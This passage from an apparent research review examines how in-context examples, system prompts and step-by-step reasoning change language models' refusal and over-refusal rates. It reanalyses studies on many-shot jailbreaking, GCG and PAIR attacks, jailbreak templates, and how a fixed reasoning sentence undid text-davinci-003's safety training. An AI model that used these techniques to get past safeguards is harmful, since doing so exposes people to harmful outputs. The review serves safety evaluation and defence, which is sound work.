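where *b* is the prior, *n* the number of examples, γ the strength of the evidence and α the rate at which additional examples lose their force. The formula gives an S-shaped curve, in which the behaviour changes slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. Its predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour on data that the researchers had left out of the fitting.

Suppose *b* is −4 and γ and α are both 0.5. The probability of the persona's answers is then 2% with no examples, 12% with 16, 50% with 64 and 88% with 144. A tester who stopped at 16 examples would miss most of the change. If further safety training lowered *b* to −6, the probability with no examples would fall to about 0.2%, but it would still reach 50% with 144 examples instead of 64. The score without examples would look about seven times better, but a long enough run of examples would still overcome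 the training.

Arora and colleagues found this pattern when they compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Instruction tuning lowered the prior for harmful behaviour, but enough examples brought the behaviour back. They measured the probabilities the models assigned to example answers, which is less direct than judging what the models write. Formulas with no Bayesian basis fitted their data about as well, so they don't claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners.

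Compliance doesn't always grow this way. GPT-OSS-20B's compliance stayed low with as many as 128 examples, and their order made almost no difference. Dai and Patel suspect that OpenAI trained the model to resist long runs of harmful examples, though they have no direct evidence. They used fewer examples than the hundreds in the 2024 attacks, so compliance could still rise at some point beyond 128.

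Gemma-4-31B, another recent model, has no such resistance. On plain requests, it complied 22.4% of the time, compared with 33.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. After 48 harmless examples followed by 16 harmful ones, Gemma complied at least 51% of the time and Llama about 23%. Choosing the safer model by its score on plain requests would therefore have favored the one that complied more than twice as often after the examples.

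## Examples combined with two kinds of system prompt

Products that use examples usually place them after a system prompt, and the two may affect each other. SG-Bench tested one such combination but left its effect unclear. Wang and colleagues, another group at Peking University, tested a role-oriented and a task-oriented prompt against jailbreak templates in February 2026, each alone and with two kinds of examples. They concluded that examples strengthen role prompts and weaken task prompts, and advise deployers to use examples only with role prompts.

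### How the study worked

The role prompt began "You are a safe, helpful, and harmless AI assistant", and the task prompt began "Your task is to provide helpful, accurate, and safe responses". Both then instructed the model to refuse harmful requests, so the role prompt also contained a task instruction.

Each input contained a system prompt, then either no examples, three harmless ones, or three in which the assistant refused a harmful request, and finally the test request. One of the harmless examples was a question about the capital of France.

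Wang and colleagues took requests from four datasets: 520 from AdvBench, 300 from HarmBench, 1,442 from SG-Bench and 450 from XSTest. They put every request into each of six jailbreak templates, which made 3,120 test items for AdvBench and 16,272 altogether. Five templates are of the same kinds as those in SG-Bench, and the sixth gives the model another unethical persona. SG-Bench contains all 520 AdvBench requests, so the datasets aren't independent.

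A safety classifier, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, labeled the responses. The score is the safe rate, which is the share of responses labeled safe.

The researchers list nine models with 1 to 8 billion parameters but report results for only five of them with examples in the prompt. These are Huawei's Pangu-Embedded-7B, Meta's Llama-2-7B, and Alibaba's Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B counts as two models because they ran it with reasoning mode off and on. Of the eight models with published safe rates under attack, these were the five safest. The other three had safe rates between 21.7% and 42.1%, and examples may affect such easily jailbroken models differently.

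### The AdvBench results

The table gives safe rates in per cent for AdvBench requests inside the jailbreak templates.

| Model | No prompt | Role | Role + harmless examples | Role + refusals | Task | Task + harmless examples | Task + refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-7B | 84.3 | 94.9 | 99.2 | 98.8 | 96.0 | 94.1 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.6 | 98.8 | 99.8 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 97.8 | 82.4 |
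| Llama-2-7B | 86.5 | 95.5 | 95.1 | 97.7 | 92.7 | 83.0 | 92.8 |
| Qwen-7B | 79.0 | 94.6 | 95.2 | 99.1 | 96.5 | 75.3 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 52.0 | 90.8 | 85.8 | 77.6 | 77.4 | 72.5 | 61.5 |

Both system prompts made every model safer. The role prompt added an average of 19.4 points and the task prompt 15.7.

Wang and colleagues base their main claim on the changes they saw after adding examples. With a role prompt, the largest gain was 4.5 points, for Qwen-7B when the examples were refusals. With a task prompt, the largest loss was 21.2 points, for the same model when the examples were harmless, which left it less safe than it was with no prompt. The same thing happened to Llama-2-7B.

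With 3,120 responses per condition, two safe rates near 95% can easily differ by a percentage point through chance, so the role-prompt changes of +0.6 for Qwen-7B and −0.4 for Llama-2-7B could be noise. The larger changes are too big to be noise.

### Different models in different averages

Wang and colleagues report that harmless examples raised the safe rate by an average of 2.0 points with role prompts and lowered it by 6.6 points with task prompts. Examples of refusals raised it by an average of 2.2 points with role prompts and lowered it by 8.7 with task prompts. But only the task-prompt averages include the reasoning model. With a role prompt, that model's safe rate fell by 5.0 points with harmless examples and by 13.2 with refusals.

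The paper describes its role-prompt averages as covering the non-reasoning models, but those four models average +1.4, not the published +2.0. The average matches the published figure only if it also excludes Llama-2-7B. The table below shows averages recalculated from the AdvBench results, alongside the paper's own averages across all four datasets. All figures are changes in percentage points.

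| Combination | Reported for AdvBench | All five models | Four non-reasoning models | Four datasets (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role + harmless examples | +2.0 | +0.1 | +1.4 | −0.6 (3.1) |
| Role + refusals | +2.2 | −0.9 | +2.2 | −0.9 (5.4) |
| Task + harmless examples | −6.6 | −6.6 | −7.0 | −3.0 (7.6) |
| Task + refusals | −8.7 | −8.7 | −6.9 | −4.0 (5.4) |

Across the same five models and the four datasets, adding examples to role prompts made almost no difference on average. The average change was slightly negative, and the standard deviation across models and datasets was several times its size.

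The paper also reports the change for each model on each dataset when harmless examples are combined with a role prompt. Averaged over the datasets, Pangu gained 2.4 points and Qwen3-8B 1.0, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-7B barely changed, and the reasoning model lost 5.9. The claim that examples strengthen role prompts therefore rests largely on Pangu's results.

The losses with task prompts are more reliable, though not universal. Wang and colleagues describe them as consistent on HarmBench, but with harmless examples Qwen3-8B's safe rate there rose from 84.8% to 93.2%, while Qwen-7B's fell from 94.9% to 80.7%.

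### Main effects and interactions

Wang and colleagues call the change after adding examples an "interaction effect". In statistics, the term means more specifically that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Measuring an interaction requires a factorial experiment, which tests every combination of the factors. Here are Pangu's results on AdvBench for the combinations of a role prompt and harmless examples.

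| | No examples | Harmless examples |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 84.3 | Not tested |
| Role prompt | 94.9 | 99.2 |

The main effect of the examples is their average effect across the two rows, and the main effect of the prompt is its average effect across the two columns. If *S* is the safe rate, the interaction is

[*S*(prompt, examples) − *S*(prompt)] − [*S*(examples) − *S*(neither)].

The first bracket is the 4.3 points that Wang and colleagues report. The second requires a result for examples without a system prompt, which the study doesn't have for any model. The researchers say they tested all combinations, but three options for the system prompt and three for the examples make nine conditions, and they ran seven.

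The missing number could change the conclusion completely, as three invented values show.

| Safe rate with examples alone | Effect of examples alone | Effect with the role prompt | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84.3 | 0.0 | +4.3 | +4.3 |
| 88.6 | +4.3 | +4.3 | 0.0 |
| 95.0 | +10.7 | +4.3 | −6.4 |

If the true value were 84.3, the examples would work only in combination with the role prompt, as Wang and colleagues propose. If it were 88.6, the examples would help equally with or without the role prompt. If it were 95.0, they would help less with the role prompt than without it, because the two would partly duplicate each other.

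The study can still compare role prompts with task prompts, because the missing result cancels out when we subtract the effect of examples under a task prompt from their effect under a role prompt. On average, the effect of harmless examples was 6.7 points better with the role prompt, and the effect of refusal examples was 7.8 points better. For refusal examples, the role prompt was better in all five models. This is the study's strongest finding, but it is narrower than the headline, since it means only that adding examples had a more favorable effect with the role prompt than with the task prompt.

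Harmless examples made Qwen3-8B safer with both prompts, but which prompt they helped more depends on how we measure the change. With the task prompt, they cut the share of unsafe responses from 6.9% to 2.2%, a drop of 4.7 points, or about two thirds of the total. With the role prompt, they cut it from 1.2% to 0.2%, a drop of only 1.0 point but about five sixths of the total.

Each kind of prompt also had only one wording, which may explain the difference. Gupta and Tanwisuth avoided this problem in their study of system prompts by writing three wordings for every combination of priority and clarity. They also found that telling a model what to do when unsure didn't increase the intended behaviour under every priority. They didn't test examples, but the same approach would work for them.

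### Results for examples alone

Two other studies come close to filling the gap. *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) placed one or two example refusals before AdvBench requests disguised with automated attacks. It added no safety prompt, but each model kept its standard system message. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded for two of the attack methods. GCG adds a string of characters to the request, here one developed on other models, and PAIR uses a second language model to reword the request repeatedly.

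| Model | GCG, no examples | GCG, two refusals | PAIR, no examples | PAIR, two refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 60 | 4 | 59 | 48 |
| Llama-2-7B | 21 | 0 | 26 | 2 |
| Qwen-7B | 35 | 21 | 43 | 12 |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 0 | 20 | 2 |

Two example refusals worked better than a safety reminder in the system message in nearly every case. They gave less protection against attacks tailored to them. A tailored version of GCG still succeeded against Vicuna 75% of the time, down from 95%.

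These results suggest that example refusals can make a model safer even when there is no safety role for them to reinforce. If the same were true in Wang and colleagues' experiment, part of the gain they attribute to combining examples with a safety role would come from the examples alone. The losses with task prompts would then be even more surprising, because examples that help on their own would be harmful after a task prompt.

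The more recent *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found much less benefit when it tested the same method on six open models, using plain requests from XSTest. Three models accepted fewer unsafe requests and three accepted more. Phi-3.5 had the largest fall, from 31.5% to 26.0%, and Mistral-7B had the largest rise, from 28.0% to 35.0%. XSTest has only 200 unsafe requests, so a seven-point change is 14 requests and could be due to chance. Refusals may help mainly against attacks, where there is more unsafe behaviour to prevent, but the two studies differ in too many ways to confirm this.

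### The cost in refused harmless requests

Zhang and colleagues also measured over-refusal. Adding example refusals increased full refusals of XSTest's harmless requests in four of the five models with reported figures. DeepSeek-V2-Lite's rate rose from 6.8% to 11.7%, while Qwen2-7B's fell from 8.0% to 6.4%. With the examples, Mistral accepted more unsafe requests and also refused more harmless ones.

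Wang and colleagues used XSTest too, but their analysis is weak evidence about over-refusal. They subtract the share of unsafe responses from the share of refusals and treat a large gap as a sign of refusing too much. Because 200 of the 450 XSTest requests are unsafe, a perfect model would refuse 44.4% of the total and give no unsafe responses, which would leave a gap of 44.4 points.

Their figures allow a rough estimate of the minimum share of harmless requests a model refused. Pangu refused 78.0% of the requests inside the jailbreak templates, equivalent to 351 of 450. Even if it refused all 200 unsafe ones, it must have refused at least 151 of the 250 harmless ones, or 60%. For Llama-2-7B the minimum is 70%. It may be reasonable to refuse a harmless question inside a jailbreak template, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use. The researchers give only one refusal rate per model, not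 one for each combination of prompt and examples, so we can't tell whether Pangu's safety gains came with more refusals of harmless requests.

### The disagreement with SG-Bench

Wang and colleagues' results conflict with those of SG-Bench, whichever kind of system prompt SG-Bench used. Wang and colleagues say their results clarify the earlier ones, because examples do harm specifically when they accompany a task prompt. But in SG-Bench, Mou and colleagues labelled their combination a role prompt with examples, and it raised the failure rate in all ten open models. If that label is wrong and they used a task prompt, their examples did little or no harm, which contradicts Wang and colleagues' other main finding.

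SG-Bench and the new study both tested Llama-2-7B and Qwen-7B on the SG-Bench requests, with nearly the same templates. If SG-Bench's label is correct, adding harmless examples to a role prompt had reasonably close effects on Qwen-7B, raising its failure rate by 0.3 points in SG-Bench and 1.1 points in the new study. Llama-2-7B's failure rate rose by 6.5 points in SG-Bench but didn't change in the new study.

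The choice of examples could explain this. Mou and colleagues' Alpaca examples show the assistant carrying out instructions, which may encourage a model to follow a jailbreak template's instructions too. A question about a capital city seems less likely to have that effect. The two role prompts may also have differed in wording.

The judges also differed, as SG-Bench used Llama Guard. A stricter judge would raise the failure rate both with and without examples, so the difference in judges could explain the disagreement only if their scores depended on something the examples changed, such as the length or style of the answers. Scoring both sets of Llama-2-7B responses with both judges would show whether this was the case.

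The overall averages differ partly because the studies tested different models. In the new study, Pangu and Qwen3-8B were the models that clearly gained from adding harmless examples to a role prompt, and both are newer than any model in SG-Bench. Newer models may be better at following a safety instruction when other text comes after it, but two models are too few to show this.

### Does the prompt lose attention?

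Wang and colleagues explain the losses with task prompts by what they call attention dilution. As a model processes text, it gives each earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. If token *i* has a raw score *s*ᵢ, its weight is

αᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ).

Adding examples adds terms to the sum at the bottom, so the instruction's share of attention falls if the scores stay the same. For an instruction of length *L*₀ and examples of total length *L*_F, the researchers state that the expected share is

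E[α_instruction] = O(*L*₀ / (*L*₀ + *L*_F)).

The O means the share is at most a constant multiple of the ratio. If every word had the same score, the share would equal the ratio. The task prompt has 26 words, and three harmless examples as long as the published one would have 75 in total, so the instruction would receive 26/101 of the attention, or about 26%.

The formula also applies to a role prompt. The one in this study has 22 words, so its share is 22/97, or about 23%. If dilution were the cause, it should have weakened the role prompt slightly more.

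To explain why it didn't, Wang and colleagues point out that a role prompt sits at the start of the input, where tokens tend to attract extra attention. But the task prompt sits there too. They argue in their proof that examples push the task instruction into the middle of the input, where models retrieve information less reliably. However, they define the input as the system prompt followed by the examples, so adding examples leaves the task instruction at the beginning.

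The calculation also leaves out the jailbreak template and the request. If these add 250 words, the task instruction's share falls only from 9.4% (26/276) to 7.4% (26/351). A change that small seems unlikely to explain Qwen-7B's 21-point drop, especially since the same examples made Qwen3-8B safer.

The content of the examples evidently matters. Wang and colleagues say that refusals do more damage on average because they are longer, but the one refusal example they publish has 22 words, compared with 25 for the harmless one. If length were the main cause, examples of similar length should have similar effects. With a task prompt, however, harmless examples lowered Llama-2-7B's safe rate by 9.7 points, while refusals changed it by only 0.1. Harmless examples raised Qwen3-8B's safe rate by 4.7 points, and refusals lowered it by 10.7.

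Their explanation for the gains with role prompts is a Bayesian one, in which examples of safe behaviour make a safe assistant more probable. Refusals should have the same effect after a task prompt, but there they made four of the five models less safe. Wei and colleagues derived a formula from similar assumptions. They treat a model as a mixture of a harmful and a safe source of text, with weights λ and 1 − λ, and find that the risk comes within ε of the safe source's after

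*k* ≥ (1/Δ) [ln 2 + ln(1/(1 − λ)) + ln(1/ε)]

refusals, where Δ is the minimum evidence from each one. With λ and ε both at 0.05 and Δ at 1, four refusals are enough. In this model, more refusals always bring the guaranteed risk down, so it can't explain why they backfired.

Mou and colleagues also attribute their results to a shift in attention, but neither group changed the attention to see whether refusals changed. Wang and colleagues list a rise in attention entropy (more widely spread attention) among the observations that support their theory, but publish no measurements of it. They acknowledge that their explanations are hypotheses and leave attention analysis to future work.

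Researchers could test the role of length more simply, without looking inside the model, by replacing the examples with neutral text of the same length and comparing the losses. They could also vary the number of examples, which Wang and colleagues kept at three. The theory predicts that task prompts should get steadily weaker as examples are added.

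## Asking a model to think step by step

In one early experiment on models with no built-in reasoning mode, adding a single sentence asking for step-by-step reasoning more than tripled one model's rate of harmful answers, even though such an instruction doesn't mention the model's role, its rules or how to treat harmful requests. Later studies used newer models and different wording, and found much smaller changes in the rate of harmful answers. Some also found that models refused fewer harmless requests.

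### The 2022 experiment

By late 2022, researchers knew that adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt was an easy way to get better answers to maths and logic problems. In *On Second Thought, Let's Not Think Step by Step!*, Shaikh, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested how the sentence affects answers on sensitive subjects. They used three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, with and without the sentence, and collected five answers to each question.

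Three of their tests were about stereotypes. Each question offered a stereotype, its opposite and an option such as "not known", which was always correct because the question didn't give enough information to decide. The fourth test, HarmfulQ, had 200 open questions about harmful behaviour, written by one of the GPT-3 models. The researchers read the answers themselves and labelled each one as encouraging or discouraging the behaviour. The table gives the percentage that encouraged it.

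| Model | Direct answer | With "Let's think step by step" | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | 81 | 82 | +1.1 |
| text-davinci-002 | 81 | 85 | +3.9 |
| text-davinci-003 | 22 | 75 | +53.1 |

The paper reports an average rise of 19.4 points in harmful answers, but nearly all of it comes from text-davinci-003. The two older models already gave harmful answers about four fifths of the time, so their rates could not rise much further. According to Shaikh and colleagues, text-davinci-003 differed from text-davinci-002 only in its reinforcement learning, which had cut harmful answers by 59 points, and asking the model to think step by step undid most of that improvement.

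Researchers examined cases in which text-davinci-002 switched from a safe answer to a harmful one when asked to think step by step. In 13% of them, its reasoning showed some hesitation, but the model usually gave the harmful answer anyway. When the model gave harmful answers both with and without the instruction, its answers were more detailed with it.

With step-by-step reasoning, accuracy on the stereotype tests fell by an average of 11 points for text-davinci-001 and 17.5 for text-davinci-002 but rose by 2 for text-davinci-003. That last model became slightly better at avoiding stereotypes even as it became far more willing to encourage harm, so reasoning evidently didn't weaken all of its training equally.

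### Model size and an explicit instruction

Shaikh and colleagues also report that the harm from step-by-step reasoning grows with model size and shrinks when models follow instructions better. They tested size only on the stereotype questions. Across three sizes of GPT-3, from smallest to largest, the step-by-step prompt lowered accuracy by 6, 14 and 29 points on one test and by 4, 10 and 31 on another. On the third, it raised accuracy by 15 and 21 points in the two smaller models and lowered it by 5 in the largest. In Flan, a family of open models from Google, the smallest model gained 13 points on average and the larger ones generally lost about 5, but accuracy did not fall steadily at the largest sizes.

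The explicit instruction told the models to treat people equally and to choose the unknown option when they lacked information. With this instruction, the reasoning sentence still lowered text-davinci-002's score by an average of 11.8 points, but lowered text-davinci-003's by only about one. However, the instruction practically tells the models the answer to every stereotype question. The researchers didn't try a comparable instruction on HarmfulQ, so we don't know whether telling text-davinci-003 to be safe would have prevented the 53-point rise.

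### How the sentence changes an answer

In the templates that Shaikh and colleagues published, the sentence asking the model to think step by step comes after the label "A:", so the first line of the model's answer is already written. This matters because Qi and colleagues found that safety training in Llama 2 works largely through an answer's first few words.

If *x* is the request and *c* is the opening of the answer, then

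P(refusal | *x*) = Σ_c P(*c* | *x*) P(refusal | *x*, *c*).

Suppose a model opens with an apology 70% of the time and always refuses after it, but refuses only 27% of the time after any other opening. Its overall refusal rate is 0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.27, or about 78%. If a fixed sentence replaces the opening and has the same effect as the other non-apologetic ones, the rate drops to 27%. These invented numbers are close to the real results for text-davinci-003, whose share of safe answers fell from 78% to 25%. Changing the opening could therefore produce the whole drop even if the model still recognised every harmful question.

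The opening also affects what kind of text comes next. "Step by step" often introduces a worked solution or a set of directions, and a harmful answer that the paper reproduces is a numbered list. The best evidence that such associations come from training data is Wang and colleagues' work on Olmo 3. They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout part of the training text. Starting the model's answers with "Chicken" then raised its accuracy on a set of maths problems from 2.4% to 37.2%. When they edited the data so that "Okay" often introduced a question, starting with "Okay" made the model write a new question instead of solving the one it was given, and accuracy fell to 0.2%. These were base models doing maths, so applying the result to refusals is an inference.

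Each sentence the model writes becomes part of the context for the next. Once an answer contains the first step of a plan, the second step is a likely continuation, and a refusal would break the pattern. This may be why the hesitant answers from text-davinci-002 usually ended in harmful advice.

Reasoning can make a refusal more or less likely, depending on what the model writes first. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, point out that a chat model that doesn't reason first has to decide whether to refuse before it writes its first word. In models trained to imitate another model's reasoning, they found that small differences in the opening sentence of the reasoning could completely determine whether the model refused.

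Shaikh and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis. They didn't run a control with a neutral sentence of the same length in the same place, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the invitation to reason and how much came from filling the position where a refusal would normally begin.

### Explaining the request before answering it

*Think Before Refusal* tested an instruction that lets the model choose how its response begins. Five Gemma and Llama chat models answered the XSTest requests under two system prompts that differed only in whether they told the model to explain the request first. All figures are percentages.

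| Model | Harmless refused, direct | Harmless refused, explaining first | Harmful answered, direct | Harmful answered, explaining first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 2B | 52 | 46 | 0 | 1 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 48 | 32 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 16 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 14 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13 | 7 | 2 | 1 |

All five models refused fewer harmless requests. Gemma 1 7B had the largest drop, equivalent to 40 of the 250 requests. Compliance with harmful requests changed by at most one percentage point, or about two of the 200 requests.

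Explaining a request before answering can help because many XSTest requests use an alarming word in an innocent sense. A model that has to explain a request to kill a Python process will probably write that this means stopping a computer program. It then bases its answer on that explanation as well as on the word "kill".

This looks like an exception to Gupta and Tanwisuth's finding that system prompts mostly change how readily a model refuses. None of their eight kinds of prompt asked for reasoning first. By their formulas, Gemma 1 7B's discriminability rose from about 2.1 to 2.8 with the explanation, while its criterion hardly moved. But Llama-2-7B seems to show the opposite. With their correction for rates of 0% and 100%, its discriminability stays at 3.8 and its criterion rises, meaning it refused less readily. One or two harmful answers are enough to change the interpretation. XSTest's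 harmful requests are too easy for these models, so the results can't show whether explaining first weakens their refusals.

*Refuse without Refusal* reports less encouraging results. It fine-tuned four base models on three kinds of refusal each, then tested the twelve resulting models with and without "Let's think step by step". Adding the phrase changed compliance with XSTest's harmless requests by between −8 and +4 points, with an average drop of about one point. Average compliance with a second set of harmless requests barely changed. Compliance with harmful requests never changed by more than three points.

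The wording may explain the difference, because a model can think step by step without working out what the request means. The models also differed, and these twelve had learned from only 1,280 examples, which may have been too few to teach them to follow a reasoning instruction.

*Think Before Refusal* also put the explanation into the training data. It fine-tuned 15 base models on 1,800 ordinary examples and 200 refusals, with or without a short reflection before each refusal. Average over-refusal on XSTest was 26% without reflections, 15% with reflections written by the model itself and 9% with reflections written by GPT-4. Compliance with XSTest's harmful requests was 3.2% without reflections, 4.7% with the model's own and 4.2% with GPT-4's. This rise is much smaller than the drop in over-refusal, but the paper's statement that safety was maintained leaves it out.

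### Prompting strategies compared

The studies so far compared step-by-step reasoning with answering directly. *ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues, 2026) compared it with other prompting strategies on GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Gemini 2.5 Pro already reasons before it answers, so the instruction to think step by step came on top of its built-in reasoning.

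In the moral classification tasks, the models judged whether behaviour was acceptable or who was at fault in a dispute. Some scenarios had small edits that could reverse the right answer. In the safety test, the models responded to harmful and harmless requests from WildJailbreak, most of them embedded in elaborate stories.

The overall score combines moral competence *M* and safety *S* as 2*MS* / (*M* + *S*), which is low if either is low. Safety gives equal weight to harmful compliance and over-refusal, after each is rescaled so that the worst strategy scores 0 and the best scores 1. The paper mentions eleven strategies but reports results for ten. The table shows the published figures averaged over the four models, with compliance and over-refusal as percentages.

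| Strategy | Harmful answered | Harmless refused | Overall score | Tokens per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 27.9 | 8.1 | 0.802 | 1,226 |
| Worked examples with reasons | 21.7 | 10.8 | 0.802 | 1,159 |
| Assigned role | 23.2 | 11.7 | 0.756 | 572 |
| Plan first, then answer | 44.9 | 6.4 | 0.651 | 1,301 |
| Think step by step | 48.8 | 5.0 | 0.630 | 498 |
| Analysis through two ethical frameworks | 25.5 | 17.6 | 0.510 | 1,500 |
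| Basic instruction only | 50.5 | 8.6 | 0.504 | 463 |
| Reasoning from first principles | 26.6 | 18.5 | 0.493 | 977 |
| Answer, criticise and revise | 51.3 | 4.2 | 0.222 | 5,765 |
| Five-turn thought experiment | 15.9 | 14.3 | 0.215 | 12,487 |

Thomas and colleagues conclude that short, structured prompts work better than long deliberation. Among the successful strategies, assigning the model a role required the fewest resources. In the safety test, this role was a safety-conscious assistant. When the researchers changed it to a typical reasonable adult, GPT-4.1's compliance with harmful requests rose from 30% to 40%.

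The overall score is misleading for someone interested only in refusals. The thought-experiment strategy came last because it did badly at moral classification, but it had the lowest rate of harmful answers. That rate is among the least certain of the safety results, because each model received at most 45 harmful requests with this strategy, compared with up to 230 with the basic instruction. The strategy also used about 27 times as many tokens as the basic instruction.

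"Think step by step" scored higher than the basic instruction, mainly because it led to fewer refusals of harmless requests. Those accounted for about five sixths of the rise in the safety component, from 0.358 to 0.509. The prompt did not stop many more harmful answers, and moral competence fell slightly, from 0.847 to 0.827.

| Model | Harmful answered, basic | Harmful answered, step by step | Harmless refused, basic | Harmless refused, step by step |
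|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48.7 | 44.3 | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.0 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 19.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.1 | 70.3 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.1 | 65.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

With these sample sizes, chance could explain any of the changes in harmful compliance. Claude had by far the largest drop in over-refusal. Its discriminability barely changed (from 1.8 to 1.9), which is consistent with Claude becoming less ready to refuse requests in general.

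The models may also have done little extra reasoning. Average token use in the safety test changed by less than 3% for every model. Both prompts told the models to "Answer the user's request directly and safely" and to keep the response brief, which discourages step-by-step reasoning.

Including reasoning in the worked examples had a clearer effect on one model, Gemini. When the examples gave a sentence or two explaining why the assistant answered or refused, Gemini's harmful compliance fell from 29.5% to 9.2%, but its over-refusal rose from 2.3% to 19.2%. Its discriminability fell from about 2.5 to 2.2, so the reasons made it more cautious without helping it tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Thomas and colleagues ran each test only once and drew the examples from the same datasets as the test items, which may have favoured both strategies that used examples.

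### Whether the findings conflict

The studies mostly agree on false refusals, which fell in all five chat models in *Think Before Refusal* and all four in *ProMoral-Bench*, but hardly changed in the models fine-tuned for *Refuse without Refusal*. Shaikh and colleagues didn't measure false refusals because HarmfulQ has no matching set of harmless questions.

Moral classification is a separate ability from refusing harmful requests. The step-by-step instruction changed accuracy on the acceptability judgments by about two points at most. On the harder task of assigning fault, it raised Claude's score by 5 points and lowered GPT-4.1's by 4. In SG-Bench, reasoning first made most models worse at judging whether an answer was safe. We can't infer much from these results about whether a model will refuse, since the thought experiment produced poor classification but few harmful answers.

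Studies disagree mainly about how much step-by-step prompting increases harmful answers. Asking text-davinci-003 to think step by step raised its rate of harmful answers by 53 points, but no later comparison of direct and step-by-step prompts found a rise of more than six. Three of the models in *ProMoral-Bench* answered about half or more of the harmful requests under the basic instruction, which left plenty of room for an increase, so the difference can't be explained by requests that were easy to refuse. Newer models may have learned to refuse even after they start reasoning.

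But the later prompts also differed from the 2022 one, and that could matter as much as the difference between the models. *Think Before Refusal* and *ProMoral-Bench* both included an instruction to be safe, and neither wrote the first line of the model's answer. A fair test would use one model and put the same step-by-step sentence in the system prompt, in the user's message or at the start of the answer, each with and without a safety instruction. If harmful answers rose only when the sentence began the answer, the 2022 result would be mainly an effect of controlling the model's first words, and less an effect of reasoning.

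## Turning a reasoning model's thinking on or off

Many models with a built-in reasoning mode let the user or developer switch it off, so researchers can compare the same model with and without thinking. In most of the evidence from 2026, thinking tends to raise refusals of both harmful and harmless requests or lower both, depending on the model. This is less encouraging than the theory, which is that thinking first gives a model a chance to notice that a disguised request is harmful or that an alarming one is innocent.

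### Four models and 5,385 requests

The most detailed study is *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, which Narutatsu Ri, Abhishek Panigrahi and Sanjeev Arora of Princeton University published in June 2026. They tested Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B on 2,500 harmful requests and 2,885 harmless ones.

The test requests were deliberately hard, because standard test sets left too little room for comparison. Of the harmful ones, 2,000 were disguised requests from WildJailbreak, and 500 came from FORTRESS, a set of adversarial prompts that experts wrote about weapons, political violence and crime. Olmo complied with 88.7% of the FORTRESS requests, for example, but with only 3.4% of those in AdvBench, a standard set. The harmless requests, also harder than usual, came from three collections that test for over-refusal. GPT-OSS refused 58.1% of the requests from the hard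 part of OR-Bench, compared with 7.9% of the safe prompts in XSTest.

Four classifiers labelled each final answer as a refusal or not. The researchers didn't label the reasoning traces. When they needed a single label, they counted an answer as a refusal if at least three classifiers did. Any other answer counted as compliance, apparently including a harmless story written in reply to a harmful request disguised as fiction, so the compliance rates are high.

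### Predicting the outcome from the first token

Ri and colleagues used the same kind of probe that Cao and colleagues used on chat models. They fitted it to each model's internal state at the first token of its trace, to predict whether the model would refuse in its final answer, after the whole trace. They tested the probe on requests they had not used to fit it.

They report the results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Suppose we pick at random one request that the model went on to refuse and one that it went on to answer. Then

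AUROC = P(refused request scores higher) + ½ P(the scores are equal).

A probe that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. The four models' values ranged from 0.84 to 0.95, apparently with harmful and harmless requests tested separately, and from 0.90 to 0.97 with the two sets combined. The combined test is easier because a probe would do fairly well just by telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

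When the researchers converted the scores into yes-or-no predictions, the probes were right 76% to 88% of the time, giving equal weight to refusals and answers. That is a strong result for predictions made before any visible thinking.

A classifier given only the first word of the trace did little or no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.60 on the combined set. So the information is in the model's internal state, and a person reading that word wouldn't see it. Probes at earlier positions did poorly over most of the request and improved sharply near the end of the input. In chat models too, the signal of a coming refusal is strongest just before the response begins.

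Ri and colleagues found that, in nine models including the larger Qwen3-32B, the internal states that lead to refusals and those that lead to answers become harder to separate further into the trace, then easier to separate near the end. Halfway through their traces, models write about many different things, which increases the variation within each group. This would lower the measure of separation even if the decision stayed the same, so the pattern doesn't necessarily mean that the decision becomes uncertain in the middle.

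### How much the trace changes

To find out whether later thinking alters the result, the researchers sampled eight traces for each request and cut each one after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. From every cut they generated eight final answers. If a share *q* of the eight were refusals, they scored the disagreement as

4*q*(1 − *q*),

which is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. Eight fair coin tosses would score 0.875 on average. In all four models, the average was already below 0.2 after the first fifth of the trace. A single dissenting answer out of eight scores 0.44, so the eight answers must have agreed completely for more than half of the cut traces.

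Ri and colleagues conclude that thinking works more like completing a text than like reconsidering a decision. This is consistent with Yamaguchi and colleagues' finding that the opening sentence of a trace can determine whether a model refuses. But the score measures only how well responses agree when the trace is cut at the same point. A model could switch from consistently answering after 20% of its trace to consistently refusing after 100%, and still score close to zero both times.

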